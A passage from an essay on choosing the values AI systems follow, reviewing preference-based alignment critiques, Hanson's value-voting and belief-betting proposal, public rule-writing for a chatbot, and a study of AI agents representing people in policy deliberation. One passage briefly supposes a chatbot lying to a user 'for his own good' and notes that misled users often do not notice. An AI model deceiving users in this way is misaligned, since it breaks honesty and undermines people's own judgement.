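*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not aim to satisfy preferences, even informed ones. Information can correct a mistake, but it doesn't show whether to follow a person's old wishes or their new ones when those wishes changed because of addiction, social pressure or a deliberate change of life.

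They also argue that RLHF annotators are judging how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than reporting their own preferences. The annotators' choices are evidence about a standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want that standard to fit the AI's role. A good general assistant would not presume to know a person's values. It would help someone facing a hard choice to understand the options, without pretending to know which was best, and it would take account of other people. It would give Daniel the figures for workshops, ask how he would cope with failure, and mention his wife.

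The people affected should negotiate these standards, and a simple majority vote may be the wrong way to settle them. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, for instance, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders could have a veto. For judgements of harm, developers might choose annotators from the groups most exposed to it. Lay people in these groups tend to know more about its effects and may predict them better than other raters, because they have experienced them.

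When people cannot agree, they can often use separate systems if these do little harm to others. Where separate systems would do more harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for at least minimal safety standards. They also suggest using rules that people would hypothetically accept. But somebody then has to predict what people would accept, which raises some of the same difficulties as informed preferences.

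### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed dividing the work between the public and forecasters. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he says democracy is a way of combining both people's values and their information, but that it combines their information badly. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes a system in which voters would say what they want through representatives, who would oversee a measure of national welfare. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise that measure.

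Suppose traders expect the welfare index to reach 103 if a bill passes and 101 if it fails. The bill would then become law. Officials would later measure welfare, and bets on what would happen if the bill passed would pay out according to the result. Bets on what would happen if it failed would be void. Traders who predicted what they hoped for, rather than what they expected, would therefore lose money.

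The public might decide what a chatbot's advice should achieve, such as few regrets after a year and no harm to relatives. Forecasters would then predict which answers would achieve this. Lay raters would no longer have to guess how a relative will react, and forecasters would not decide how much the relative's feelings count.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. One worry is that people object to some actions regardless of the consequences. The measure of welfare in Hanson's paper can account for this by including actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. A chatbot that lied to Daniel for his own good could lose points for the lie.

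A harder problem is that choosing a measure already involves predictions. "Few regrets after a year" is a good measure only if people recognise by then what went wrong, and users misled by a chatbot often do not. Voters might also choose a measure because they expect it to favour a policy they already support. And many people learn what they value by looking at the options. Daniel may not know how much debt would trouble him until the adviser shows him what he would owe.

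Complete separation therefore seems unlikely, but partial separation would still help, as it would have in the psychiatrists' dispute over chatbot replies. A developer could ask people what matters to them, show them forecasts, and then ask again.

### Asking the public for rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own rules. Members of the public can evidently write workable rules, but this result doesn't show that they chose the right ones. The model would also follow the principles most participants chose even when serving users who rejected them.

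Those participants voted on short statements. Deliberative polls give people more time to discuss a subject in small groups, and measure their opinions before and after. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the shifts in opinion from four large American polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence users' views. In one of these polls, 393 people considered how human-like and how flexible chatbots should be. The standard assumes that deliberation improves opinions, which a before-and-after comparison cannot prove. Such events also take a lot of participants' time, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out.

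Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could save people some of that time. Their 746 American participants divided a budget among four priorities on subjects such as deepfakes and privacy. Each person took part in three processes, in random order and on different subjects, and gave their preferred budget before and after each process.

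| Process | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| An AI agent interviewed the participant, then spoke for them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Most people preferred to take part themselves, although they generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. One participant represented by an agent felt they "had no agency in the discussion". People may therefore want a say for its own sake, not only to get the result they favour. The study did not include a discussion among humans, and participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer such a discussion to being represented by an agent.

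Participants' own budgets also changed after the discussions, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. No comparison group filled in the budget twice without a discussion, so part of this change may just be people answering a little differently the second time. That is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two figures, which suggests that arguing for a view makes people reconsider it more than having an agent argue it for them.

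Discussion can change an opinion without improving it. Participants heard arguments mostly from AI agents. In thousands of discussions that the same team simulated, agents had more influence on the final budget when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later, none of which made their priorities more deserving.

The budgets also mixed values with predictions. One option for biological research was to restrict AI tightly "to make it harder to create bioweapons". A participant who gave it 40% might care a lot about safety, or might just believe that restrictions work. An option on the economy came closer to a pure question of value, because it would protect human jobs by law "even if the humans are worse than AI", which made the downside explicit.

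Researchers could test whether considered opinions are better by giving participants an agreed forecast for each option, checking whether they understood it, and asking them some months later which of their two budgets they stood by.
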